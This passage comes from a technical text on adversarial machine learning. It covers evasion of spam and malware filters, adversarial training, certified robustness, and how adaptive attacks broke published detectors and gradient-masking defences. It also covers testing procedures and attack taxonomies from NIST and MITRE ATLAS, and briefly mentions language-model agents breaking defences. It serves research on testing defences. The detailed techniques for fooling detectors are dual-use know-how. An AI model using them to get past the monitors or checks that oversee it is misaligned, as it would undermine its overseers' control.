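The sum includes *x′* itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because the ordinary filter accepts it or because a disguise would cost too much. The filter itself runs the minimum cost attack to determine which originals belong in the sum.

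On the Ling-Spam collection, with the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate email, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam emails when the spammer could add 20 words, while the new filter missed 93. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164. It also blocked fewer legitimate emails, because the filter treats an undisguised email that looks slightly like spam as probably legitimate, on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised it.

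This reasoning fails if the attacker is less careful than assumed. Suppose the toy filter's spammer can add one word. An email with "click", "offer" and "cash" scores 0.2, so he should add "meeting". If he doesn't, the formula gives the unchanged email a probability of zero under spam, and the new filter delivers it. Barreno and colleagues point out this weakness. On Ling-Spam, where 20 added words could disguise every spam email, applying the formula strictly would let through nearly all unmodified spam. The designer can prevent this by also blocking whatever the ordinary filter blocks, but she then loses the reduction in false positives.

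Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the classifier keep adapting, and in the test with added words neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that had helped spam get through in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became useful again.

Their defender moves last, an order that Brückner and Scheffer (2011) reversed in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the designer commits to a classifier, and the senders then change their emails in response. The senders incur a loss when the filter gives an email a high score and a penalty, with strength ρ, for changing it. The designer looks for the classifier weights that serve her best after the senders have responded.

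In the simplest version, the senders' loss is the score. If all emails count equally and features can change by any amount, the senders' best response lowers every score by Σ wⱼ²/ρ. With ρ = 10, that is 0.87 for the original toy filter and 0.60 for the one with even weights. The designer allows for this drop by training the filter to give spam a wider margin than legitimate email.

Brückner and Scheffer trained seven kinds of filter on samples of 400 emails and tested them on email that arrived later, in some collections years later. They counted how often one filter did significantly better than another. A more elaborate version of their game, with a logistic loss, beat an ordinary SVM in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. It also beat a version that assumed the worst possible attacker in 48 comparisons and lost in 9. Spammers want their email delivered, which isn't the same as wanting to harm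 the filter as much as possible. A defence designed for an attacker who wants to do the most harm may therefore lose accuracy without any benefit.

The game-based filters took much longer to train, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew. On the TREC 2007 collection, which covers only about three months, they gained little. Because the tests used real mail, the results reflect everything that changed over time, including changes unrelated to evading filters.

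These results also depend on the senders choosing their best response. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies the case in which both sides choose at the same time. In that case, according to Brückner and Scheffer, the designer can do arbitrarily badly if the game has several equilibria or if the attacker doesn't play the one she expects. The simultaneous model also doesn't fit attackers who can test the filter before they send anything.

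### Adversarial training

For a neural network, there is no simple formula for the attacker's best response. Adversarial training therefore simulates the attack during training. It looks for the classifier *f* that solves

minimise Σ [max ℓ(y, f(x + δ))], where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum inside the brackets is the evasion attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the designer's. Training alternates between the two:

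1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Attack each one within the budget ε, using the current network's gradient.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the attacked examples.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

If the simulated attack takes ten gradient steps, training requires about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual. The simulated attack may also fail to find the maximum loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is secure. Later attacks have broken many defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests.

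Linear classifiers need no simulation, because the maximum has an exact solution. Biggio and Roli describe a result by Huan Xu and others, who showed that for a linear SVM, training against the worst change within a budget is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights. Which penalty depends on how the attack model measures change:

| What the budget limits | Largest shift in the score | Original toy filter | Even weights |
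|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | ε × largest weight | 2.0 ε | 0.9 ε |
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) | ε × √(sum of squared weights) | 2.95 ε | 2.44 ε |
| Largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | ε × sum of the weights' sizes | 6.9 ε | 6.9 ε |

Even weights protect well against an attacker who makes a few large changes, such as a spammer who misspells words, but give no protection against one who changes every feature slightly. The email with five spam words gets past both filters once ε exceeds 3.7/6.9, or 0.54. Training against the wrong kind of change can therefore leave a classifier unprotected. Scionis and colleagues found a similar problem in neural networks when they ranked the networks under different measures of change.

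The defence lowers ordinary accuracy where the two classes are close together. If a spammer misspells "prize" in an email containing "prize" and "free", the email has the same features as a colleague's "Are you free at noon?" To block every disguised version of the spam, the designer has to block the colleague's email as well. Recent image classifiers also seem to lose a lot of ordinary accuracy when they are defended. The adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison misclassified about 40% of the images, and it would probably have made many of those errors without any attack.

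The designer can also change the classifier to reject inputs that are unlike any training data. This catches attacks that exploit empty regions of the feature space, but it also rejects unusual legitimate inputs, and more of them as the designer tightens the rejection threshold. It can't catch the spam that now looks like the colleague's email. Biggio and Roli argue that no learning algorithm can separate inputs with identical features, so the features have to resist manipulation. The designer would need to give the filter other information, such as who sent the email.

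### Certified defences

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input. Certificates are easy to obtain for linear filters because the greedy procedure finds the best attack. For example, the filter with even weights provably blocks the email with five spam words after any four word changes. The best attack on a large neural network is usually too hard to compute exactly, so we know only that the smallest successful change lies between the certified budget and the smallest attack found so far.

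Randomised smoothing provides certificates for any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the noise in every feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share *p* of the answers, with *p* above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.9, it is 1.28.

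For example, if the original toy filter uses σ = 1 and its features can have any value, the noise changes the score of the email with five spam words by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.95. The email's score of 3.7 is 1.25 standard deviations above the threshold, so about 89% of the noisy copies count as spam, and *R* is 1.25. A change of this length in the most harmful direction would bring the email to the boundary, where half the noisy copies count as spam. *R* is still valid for a curved boundary because, for a given *p*, a straight boundary is the worst case.

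A one-word change has length 1, and a two-word change has length √2, or about 1.41. The certificate therefore covers only one changed word, although the spammer needs to change three. With even weights, *R* is 1.51, which covers two changed words, although he needs to change five. The certificate is correct but far too cautious, because it measures changes by Euclidean length, while the spammer's budget is a number of words.

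Smoothing reduces accuracy because the classifier has to classify noisy copies of each input. Suppose a classifier accepts an input only if its single feature is between 0 and 1. For an input in the middle of this range, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 68% of the copies inside, so the smoothed classifier still accepts it. With σ = 1, only 38% stay inside, and the smoothed classifier rejects every input, including legitimate ones. More noise can make it possible to certify robustness to larger changes, but it also obscures finer distinctions between classes.

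Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because the designer can only estimate *p* from samples. Even if she classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a single input and they all get the same answer, she can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is above 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits *R* to 1.23.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes outside its budget. If an image classifier has *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, *R* is 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The transfer attacks that Wang and colleagues tested could change each of about 150,000 values by 16/255, a total change of Euclidean length about 24, which is nearly 40 times the certified radius. The certificate doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Adding a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to the black background of a greyscale image is a change of length 5, which also exceeds that radius, so an attacker who has poisoned the training data can use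 the patch as a trigger without contradicting the proof.

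## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Suppose the toy filter's designer notices that spammers add "meeting" to their emails. She adds a detector that blocks any email containing both "meeting" and one of the five spam words. To test it, she takes the email with all five spam words and runs the old attack, which misspells "prize" and "free" and adds "meeting". The detector catches the result. But a spammer who knows about the detector can misspell "click" instead of adding "meeting". His email then scores −0.3 and gets through with three changes, as many as before. The detector also blocks the legitimate email with "free" and "meeting", which used to arrive.

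The old attack was the best one against a filter without the detector. Its failure shows only that the detector interferes with that attack. To find out whether evasion has become harder, the designer needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Her attack model must therefore assume that the attacker knows about the detector.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines from 2019 by researchers at Google, MIT and the University of Tübingen, assumes that even a black-box attacker knows the defence. It allows the defender to keep small secrets, comparable to a cryptographic key, if she can easily replace them after a leak and the attacker cannot extract them with queries. Random numbers that the classifier draws afresh for every input qualify. An attacker could work out a single fixed random number added to every output by comparing the outputs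 with those he expected, so that number would not qualify.

The designer of a defence has to show that no attack defeats it, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Many early defences tried to classify adversarial images correctly. When most of them failed, researchers began trying to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers. One attacker didn't know there was a detector. Another knew the detection method but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The strongest had full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector.

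The table shows four of the methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the average Euclidean length of the change that the fully informed attacker made to an image. Without a defence, the average length was 2.05.

| Method | Attacks stopped if the attacker is unaware of it | Average change by the informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Add a class for adversarial images and retrain the classifier | 98.5% | 2.26 |
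| Train a separate network to recognise adversarial images | 98% | 2.31 |
| Switch off random parts of the network and reject images whose results vary | 75% | 3.68 |
| Blur each image before classifying it | 80% | No increase |

The two methods that worked best against the unaware attacker failed every time against the informed attacker, who needed changes only 10% and 13% larger than without a defence.

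To beat the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the original classifier into a single classifier that had one more class, "adversarial". If *m* is the highest score of any ordinary class and *d* is the detector's output, which is positive for suspicious images, the new class gets the score (*d* + 1)*m*. With *m* = 10, the new class scores 12 when *d* = 0.2, so the image is labelled adversarial, and 8 when *d* = −0.2, so the image gets an ordinary label. A standard attack on the combined classifier that targets an ordinary class therefore has to fool both the original classifier and the detector.

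This approach didn't work at first against the defence that switches off random parts of the network. The defence still detected 60% of the images, because the attack's combined score was hard to optimise by gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner then drew several random versions of the network and looked for a single change that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the defence.

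They nevertheless considered this the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them. Of the ten methods, five gave no protection against the informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. Against the method with the additional class, the attacker trained a copy of the classifier on different data and used it to craft images, 98% of which also fooled the real classifier.

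One detector looked for unusual values in certain combinations of pixels. It found them in adversarial MNIST images because MNIST images have a border that is almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten some of the border pixels slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

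### Gradient masking

A defence can also make an attack fail without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose the toy filter's designer rounds every score down to a whole number. Scores below 0 stay below 0 and all others stay at 0 or above, so the filter makes the same decisions as before. But if features can take any value, a tiny change to one now usually leaves the score unchanged. The gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

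Researchers call this gradient masking. It occurred by accident in the attack on PDF detectors, where the neural network's score was almost flat around most malicious files.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the methods relied on gradient masking that followed from their design. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the attack budgets that the papers had set. They found three causes of masking and a way around each:

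- Some defences include a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but calculates the gradient as if a similar, smooth step were in its place. For the rounded toy filter, he would use the unrounded score.
- Some defences make random changes, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws before each step.
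- Some defences pass the image through a very long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the chain, or replaces it with a simple approximation when he calculates the gradient.

The table compares the accuracy that four of the defences kept under their designers' attacks and under the new ones:

| Defence | Designers' attack | New attack |
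|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from pieces of clean images, and similar transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training. Under the new attack, the combination kept 30% accuracy, whereas adversarial training alone kept 47%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one. A defence that masks gradients can therefore weaken another defence that works.

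The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack on a larger number of random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues needed only a sample of the patterns at each step of their attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random draws, and accuracy still fell to zero.

The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their designers' claims. One was the version that kept 47% accuracy. The other kept only 15% against an attacker with about half the budget, but its designers had tested it with a strong attack and had claimed only slightly higher accuracy.

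#### Signs of masking

Gradient masking often produces test results that would be impossible if the attacks were working properly:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so he should never do worse.
- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- Random changes fool the classifier where the gradient attack found nothing. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes.
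- A larger budget does no more harm, or an attack without any limit sometimes fails. A security evaluation curve shows both problems.

The paper on thermometer encoding already contained such a result. The defended network's accuracy was 80% under the paper's white-box attack but 67% on attack images prepared on a different network.

These signs are useful, but Athalye and colleagues say they may not cover every case of masking. An attack can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen objective.

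### Thirteen defences and their designers' own tests

In 2017, hardly any papers on new defences included an adaptive attack. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

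The table shows six of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The percentages are accuracy under attack, and the last column gives the main thing missing from the designers' attack.

| Defence | Designers' attack | New attack | Missing from the designers' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | A useful gradient |
| Combine many networks through an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% | A numerically stable gradient |
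| Train several networks to give varied answers | 48.4% | 0% | Enough steps |
| Mix the image with other images and average the results | About 57% | 43.9% | A gradient averaged over the mixtures |
| Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | A gradient averaged over the deletions |
| Train one detector per class with adversarial training | 55% | 37% | An objective that matches success |

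The last three defences kept a good deal of accuracy, but adversarial training probably accounts for most of it. The network that mixes images had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the mixing. The other two did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

The defence that keeps only the strongest signals masks gradients on purpose. A change of less than 0.1% to the input can switch the network to a different set of signals, so the gradient at any one point is useful only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image to find roughly which way to change it.

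The error-correcting code's designers had looked for masking but misread the result. Their network still classified nearly 40% of the images correctly when the attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5, a budget at which no classifier can do better than guessing. They noted that accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew and took this as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a few unnecessary calculations at the end of the network, removed them, and got a usable gradient.

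#### When the attack pursues the wrong objective

The defence with one detector per class didn't seem to mask gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. In one version, it chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack was meant to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1. If the attack adds 10 to all three, the highest wrong score rises from 3 to 13, but the right class still wins with 15. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore fail to fool the classifier.

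Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For this defence, they took each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over the highest-scoring other class. Once the class was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defence would not reject the image as doubtful.

Another of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores shift. It caught 71.4% of adversarial images in its designers' tests because common attacks produce images with recognisable features. Attacks that look for the smallest change produce images very close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the result, while attacks that make the largest change allowed leave the classifier unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both features by altering the attacked image until its class scores matched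 those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence caught 17% of the resulting images. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, even though it flags a small share of ordinary images by mistake.

The result of thirteen out of thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample. But they reported on every defence they picked, and the teams behind twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results.

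*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences against adaptive attacks and found that the combinations were not much harder to beat than the individual defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) studied defences for large language models and reached a conclusion similar to that of Tramèr and colleagues.

### A procedure for testing a defence

The guidelines of 2019 and the case studies suggest the following order of work:

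1. State the attack model and the claim. A complete claim might be that the classifier keeps 90% accuracy when the attacker knows everything and can change each pixel value by up to 0.031.
2. Try simple attacks. Start with a standard gradient attack and random noise, and run the same attacks on the undefended classifier. If they fail there too, the attack probably contains a mistake. If the defence is random, fix the random numbers first and check that the attack then works.
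3. Adapt the attack to the defence. Include every part of the defence in the calculation, use smooth substitutes where there is no useful gradient, and average over any randomness. Choose an objective whose value rises only when the attack gets stronger.
4. Run the attack until it stops improving. Double the number of steps, start from several random points, and try at least one attack that works in a different way.
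5. Raise the budget until the defence fails.
6. Report the worst result for each input over all the attacks.
7. Report accuracy without an attack and the share of legitimate inputs that the defence rejects, and publish the code and the trained classifier.

The attack model in step 1 shouldn't limit the attacker's computing time without a good reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Anyone trying to refute a security claim must also keep to the limits it states. If a designer claims security only against changes below a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may be important to know about, but it doesn't refute that claim.

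Step 3 is easier if the tester finds out which parts of a complicated defence matter. One of the thirteen defences combined three networks and added up four terms to score each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term differed much between classes. They attacked that term alone and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

An attacker could also beat the same defence more simply, by submitting one unaltered image until it was misclassified. The defence's randomness made it misclassify 5–10% of unaltered images on any given try. At an error rate of 10%, 20 attempts give the attacker an 88% chance of at least one wrong answer. Anyone writing an attack model for a random defence therefore has to state how many times the attacker can try and whether one success is enough.

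Step 4 alone can decide the outcome. For the networks trained to give varied answers, the designers had stopped their main attacks after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
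| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repetitions of that attack | 0% |

The designers had used a large number of attacks, but several were nearly identical, so they failed for the same reason.

Step 6 matters because different attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose there are four test images. One attack fools the classifier on images 1 and 2, and another fools it on images 2 and 3. Accuracy is 50% under either attack, but an attacker who can try both fools the classifier on three of the four images. If *c*(*a*(*x*)) is 1 when the classifier is right about image *x* after attack *a*, and 0 when it is wrong, the designer should report

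mean over all *x* of [min over all *a* of *c*(*a*(*x*))]

which is 25% here. If she instead averages over the images first and then picks the strongest attack, she gets 50%.

Publishing the code, as step 7 requires, makes it much easier for others to find mistakes. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detection methods they studied, even after asking for it. Tramèr and colleagues got the code for all thirteen defences they studied.

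#### Checklists without thought

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a long checklist of common mistakes but warns readers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy them all.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which proposes a defence, shows how a completed checklist can make a test look more thorough than it was. Its revised version goes through the checklist item by item. For the item requiring a precise threat model, it says that the defence has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, but not what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It also counts a well-known general attack by Carlini and Wagner as adaptive, although the guidelines recommend that attack only as a starting point, to which the tester should add knowledge of the particular defence.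 The paper does include one attack designed for its own model, so its test had some value.

### What automated tests add and miss

Many failed tests came from avoidable mistakes, such as running an attack for too few steps, and a standard set of attacks can help prevent them. The best known is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs several attacks that need no tuning, so a designer can't weaken them by choosing bad settings. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

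Four of the thirteen defences had also been tested with AutoAttack, which gives a rough idea of how much AutoAttack misses. It only partly succeeded against two of the four, while Tramèr and colleagues broke both completely. It also can't be applied directly to many other kinds of defence, such as those that detect and reject adversarial images. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore enough to refute a claim, but a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with attacks designed for it.

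Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace this work. For any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, just as rounding the toy filter's score stops gradient descent. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks, but it is less convincing against a program that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether large language models can break defences unaided. Their collection includes real defences from research and simpler ones that resemble homework exercises. An agent, a language model set up to work through a task by itself, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. Success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on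 research code, which is what a designer needs to test.

These results date from March 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do. Even with a low success rate, such an agent could already be useful to a designer, because one working attack is enough to refute a claim. If the agent finds nothing, she still has to look for an attack herself.

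## Naming attacks in a shared taxonomy

When a designer reports that her defence stopped an attack, other people need to know which attack she means. The three axes of Barreno and colleagues gave researchers a first set of names, and several groups have since published schemes of their own. The same attack can have a different name in each of them. Three examples show how the schemes differ:

- **Evaded malware detector:** a virus author adds harmless content to a malicious file until a trained detector accepts it.
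- **Backdoored image classifier:** an attacker adds images with a white patch and a wrong label to the training data. Later he puts the patch on any image he wants misclassified.
- **Copied model:** a customer of an online classifier sends it many images and trains a copy on the answers.

### Three attacks in four schemes

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), looked at the whole data pipeline, not just the learning algorithm. In a car that recognises traffic signs, a camera photographs the sign, software turns the photograph into numbers, the classifier computes a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker can interfere with the collection or processing of the data, corrupt the classifier or tamper with its output. The pipeline view therefore includes attacks that don't involve learning, such as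 changing the classifier's signal to the brakes.

Papernot and colleagues sort attacks within the pipeline by phase (training or inference, when the trained model is used) and by the property the attacker violates. In the version published in 2018, they also rank attackers in the training phase. The weakest can only read training data, stronger ones can add or alter data, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm.

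The most official scheme is in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute. Huang and colleagues used the same title for a 2011 paper. Most people cite the NIST report by its number, NIST AI 100-2. It is voluntary guidance, meant mainly to give security specialists and machine learning researchers a common language.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. It divides an attack into steps and sorts each step by tactic, the attacker's goal for that step, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection.

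| Scheme | Evaded malware detector | Backdoored image classifier | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, with Huang and colleagues' privacy category | Exploratory integrity | Causative integrity | Exploratory privacy |
| Papernot and colleagues | Inference phase, integrity | Training phase, integrity | Inference phase, confidentiality |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Evasion, an integrity violation | Backdoor poisoning, an integrity violation | Model extraction, a privacy compromise |
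| MITRE ATLAS | Defence evasion | Persistence for the poisoning, attack staging for adding the patch | Exfiltration, or attack staging if the copy serves to plan another attack |

The first three schemes largely agree about these attacks. ATLAS differs because it describes an operation rather than a single result. NIST cites an ATLAS case in which researchers trained a model to imitate ProofPoint's email protection, then used what they learned to get past the real system. In NIST's terms these are two attacks, a model extraction and an evasion, while ATLAS lists them as steps of one case in the order they happened. This format is useful for reconstructing an incident or finding the earliest point at which it could have been stopped. It is less useful for comparing two evasion attacks, because both would have the same entry.

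### NIST's scheme for predictive AI

NIST treats predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, separately from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Pattern classifiers are predictive AI. NIST classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The stage is either training or deployment. There are three goals:

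- In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- In an integrity violation, he makes the system work against its purpose and produce predictions that serve his own.
- In a privacy compromise, he obtains restricted information about the training data or about the model.

The attacker needs one or more of six capabilities:

| Capability | What it means | Example |
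|---|---|---|
| Training data control | He can add or modify some training samples | Adding images with a white patch |
| Model control | He can change the model's parameters | Sending false updates when many participants train one model together |
| Testing data control | He can modify inputs when the model is in use | Padding a malicious file |
| Label limit | He can't choose the labels of his training samples | Sending spam that a filter learns as spam |
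| Source code control | He can change the learning program or a library that it uses | Tampering with the random number generator |
| Query access | He can submit inputs and see the answers | Copying an online classifier |

A backdoor attack usually requires control of both training data and testing data. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need both. Classifying attacks by capability therefore shows whether the attacker must control testing data, which the label "causative integrity" does not specify.

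NIST divides attackers by their knowledge into the usual white-box, gray-box and black-box categories, and refers to Suciu and colleagues' FAIL framework for the cases in between.

"Label limit" is an odd entry in the list of capabilities because it is something the attacker cannot do. More importantly, the list covers what the attacker controls but not how much. An attacker has training data control whether he adds one email to the training data or supplies half of it, yet the best setting for Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector depended on this share. The designer can use NIST's categories to decide which kind of attack to simulate, but she has to decide for herself how much the attacker controls.

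### Overlapping categories

NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive AI has a circle for each of the attacker's three goals and links each attack to the capabilities it requires. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels of his samples, appears in both the availability and integrity circles, and the index of attacks also lists it twice. In June 2025 NIST announced that the page with this index contains an error, but the diagram and the text both support the double entry.

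Both entries are correct, because an attacker who uses no false labels can violate either availability, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, or integrity, as in the attack on Drebin. "Clean-label" names a restriction on the attacker, so it doesn't belong in a list sorted by harm.

The identification numbers have the same problem. Clean-label poisoning has the number NISTAML.012, which begins with the code for availability, even when the attack violates integrity. Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model directly, has separate numbers for availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. Anyone counting incidents by number would therefore group availability and integrity violations together for clean-label poisoning but separate them for model poisoning.

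Supply chain attacks are a top-level category alongside the three goals, although they have no circle in the diagram. They are defined by how the malicious part arrives, through a supplier of models or components, and not by the harm it causes. NIST's example is Dropout Attack, in which the attacker manipulates the randomness used in training so that the model does worse on chosen classes. If the attacker had caused the same harm with poisoned data, the attack would be classified under one of the goals. A separate category is useful to companies that buy models, because they have to check their suppliers whatever the harm would be. But an attack can belong to this category and another at once.

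Another overlap is harder to see. Unlike Barreno and colleagues, NIST has no axis for specificity in its predictive scheme and partly builds it into the goals. It describes availability poisoning as typically damaging the model on all samples, and targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations that affect a small set of samples. This changes the classification of some attacks:

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues | NIST |
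|---|---|---|
| Poison a spam filter so that it blocks legitimate email in general | Availability, indiscriminate | Availability |
| Poison a spam filter so that it blocks a rival's bid | Availability, targeted | Integrity, as targeted poisoning |
| Poison a detector in a factory so that it misses real attacks | Integrity | Availability |

The entry for the rival's bid follows from NIST's definitions, and the factory example comes from NIST itself. Some detectors for industrial control systems retrain on data from normal operation because the equipment changes slowly over time. During this retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector later misses a real attack. NIST describes this under availability poisoning, although the attacker's aim of making the detector miss an attack fits NIST's own definition of an integrity violation.

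A designer who looks up defences by category could be misled here. NIST says that availability poisoning is usually easy to detect because standard performance measures fall sharply. This is true of a spam filter that blocks a third of legitimate email, but a factory detector that misses only one kind of attack might look normal on every test that doesn't include that attack.

NIST also misplaces some older work. It cites Kearns and Li for an early example of evasion, but their theorem is about attackers who control training examples. It describes the attack on SpamBayes as white-box, with an attacker who knows the training data, but the dictionary attack requires no knowledge of the victim's email. These errors don't affect the definitions, but readers should check the original paper before relying on NIST's classification of a particular attack.

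### Words that change their meaning

Even when two sources use the same word for an attack, they may not mean the same thing. "Integrity" and "availability" have shifted the most:

| Source | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Gets malicious input through as false negatives | Denies service, usually through false positives |
| Papernot and colleagues | Produces outputs or behaviour that the attacker has chosen | Keeps legitimate users from meaningful outputs or from the system's features |
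| NIST | Makes the system misperform in a way that serves the attacker | Disrupts timely and reliable access |

The later definitions also suit classifiers without a malicious class, but they overlap more. For example, an attacker who gets a rival's bid blocked both obtains the output he chose and denies a legitimate user the service. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that integrity and availability attacks are closely related in goal and method. They also point out that availability is poorly defined for a model on its own and makes sense only for the system around it.

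A shared term can change meaning from one paper to another. In their user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) summarise the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues and describe an integrity attack as one whose aim is "to get false positives out of the model". In the taxonomy that Huang and colleagues extended, the definition refers to false negatives. The difference may come from the word "positive". If it means "accepted" instead of "malicious", spam that gets through is a false positive. Kakkad and colleagues' definition doesn't say which class is positive, so a reader used to the security convention, in which "positive" means "malicious", will take it to mean the opposite of the original.

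Papernot and colleagues use "white-box" loosely, for any attacker who has some information about the model or its training data, while NIST reserves the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system. An attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights is therefore white-box under Papernot's definition and gray-box under NIST's. A defence that withstands "white-box attacks" in the loose sense may never have been tested against an attacker who could compute its gradient.

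Papernot and colleagues also use "exploratory" in two senses in one paper. In the introduction, it means attacks that produce outputs the attacker has chosen, as distinct from oracle attacks, which extract the model. In the threat model, it covers all attacks at inference time, including those that only collect information.

"Adaptive" is also ambiguous. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who work together, object to using it for an attacker who knows the defence. They argue that everyone in computer security generally assumes the attacker knows the defence, and that an adaptive attacker is one who changes his next query according to the answers he has received. They call an attacker who doesn't know the defence "naïve". An advantage of their usage is that it treats the informed attacker as the normal case. However, the older sense is now so common in papers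 on defences that writers have to say which sense of "adaptive" they mean.

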